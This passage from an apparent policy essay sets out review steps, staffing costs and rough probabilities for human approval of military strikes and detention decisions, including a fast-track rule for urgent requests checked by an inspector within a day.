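4. She sends the request back and asks for a different hour. When the revised order arrives, she checks the coordinates, weapon and time on the second screen before she signs.
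5. A month later, an inspector compares the official report on the strike with local accounts and sends her the result.

The work before the decision takes perhaps six hours of staff time, which fits easily into 40 hours. Doing it for 340 targets a day would require many more staff, so a ministry might reserve the full set for strikes in towns.

The officer in step 3 matters most. Suppose the inventory lists a contrary fact 80% of the time, he finds a listed fact 75% of the time, and her two images would show it 40% of the time. If these chances are independent, she learns the fact 76% of the time. If the headquarters picks an officer who finds only 20% of listed facts, that falls to about 50%.

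For a detention, the person's lawyer is the natural opposing presenter and may know things that no inventory contains. The second screen would show which version of the risk program produced the score and whether that version can recommend release at all. The later check would count how many released people came to their hearings, though this would not show how the people still in detention would have behaved.

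When a request can't wait, such as when the militia is loading rockets onto a launcher, the approver may have to decide from the newest image and the second screen alone. The rules should allow this as long as an inspector reviews the decision within a day and the ministry counts how often it happens. Without these checks, a headquarters that wants fewer questions can mark more of its requests urgent.
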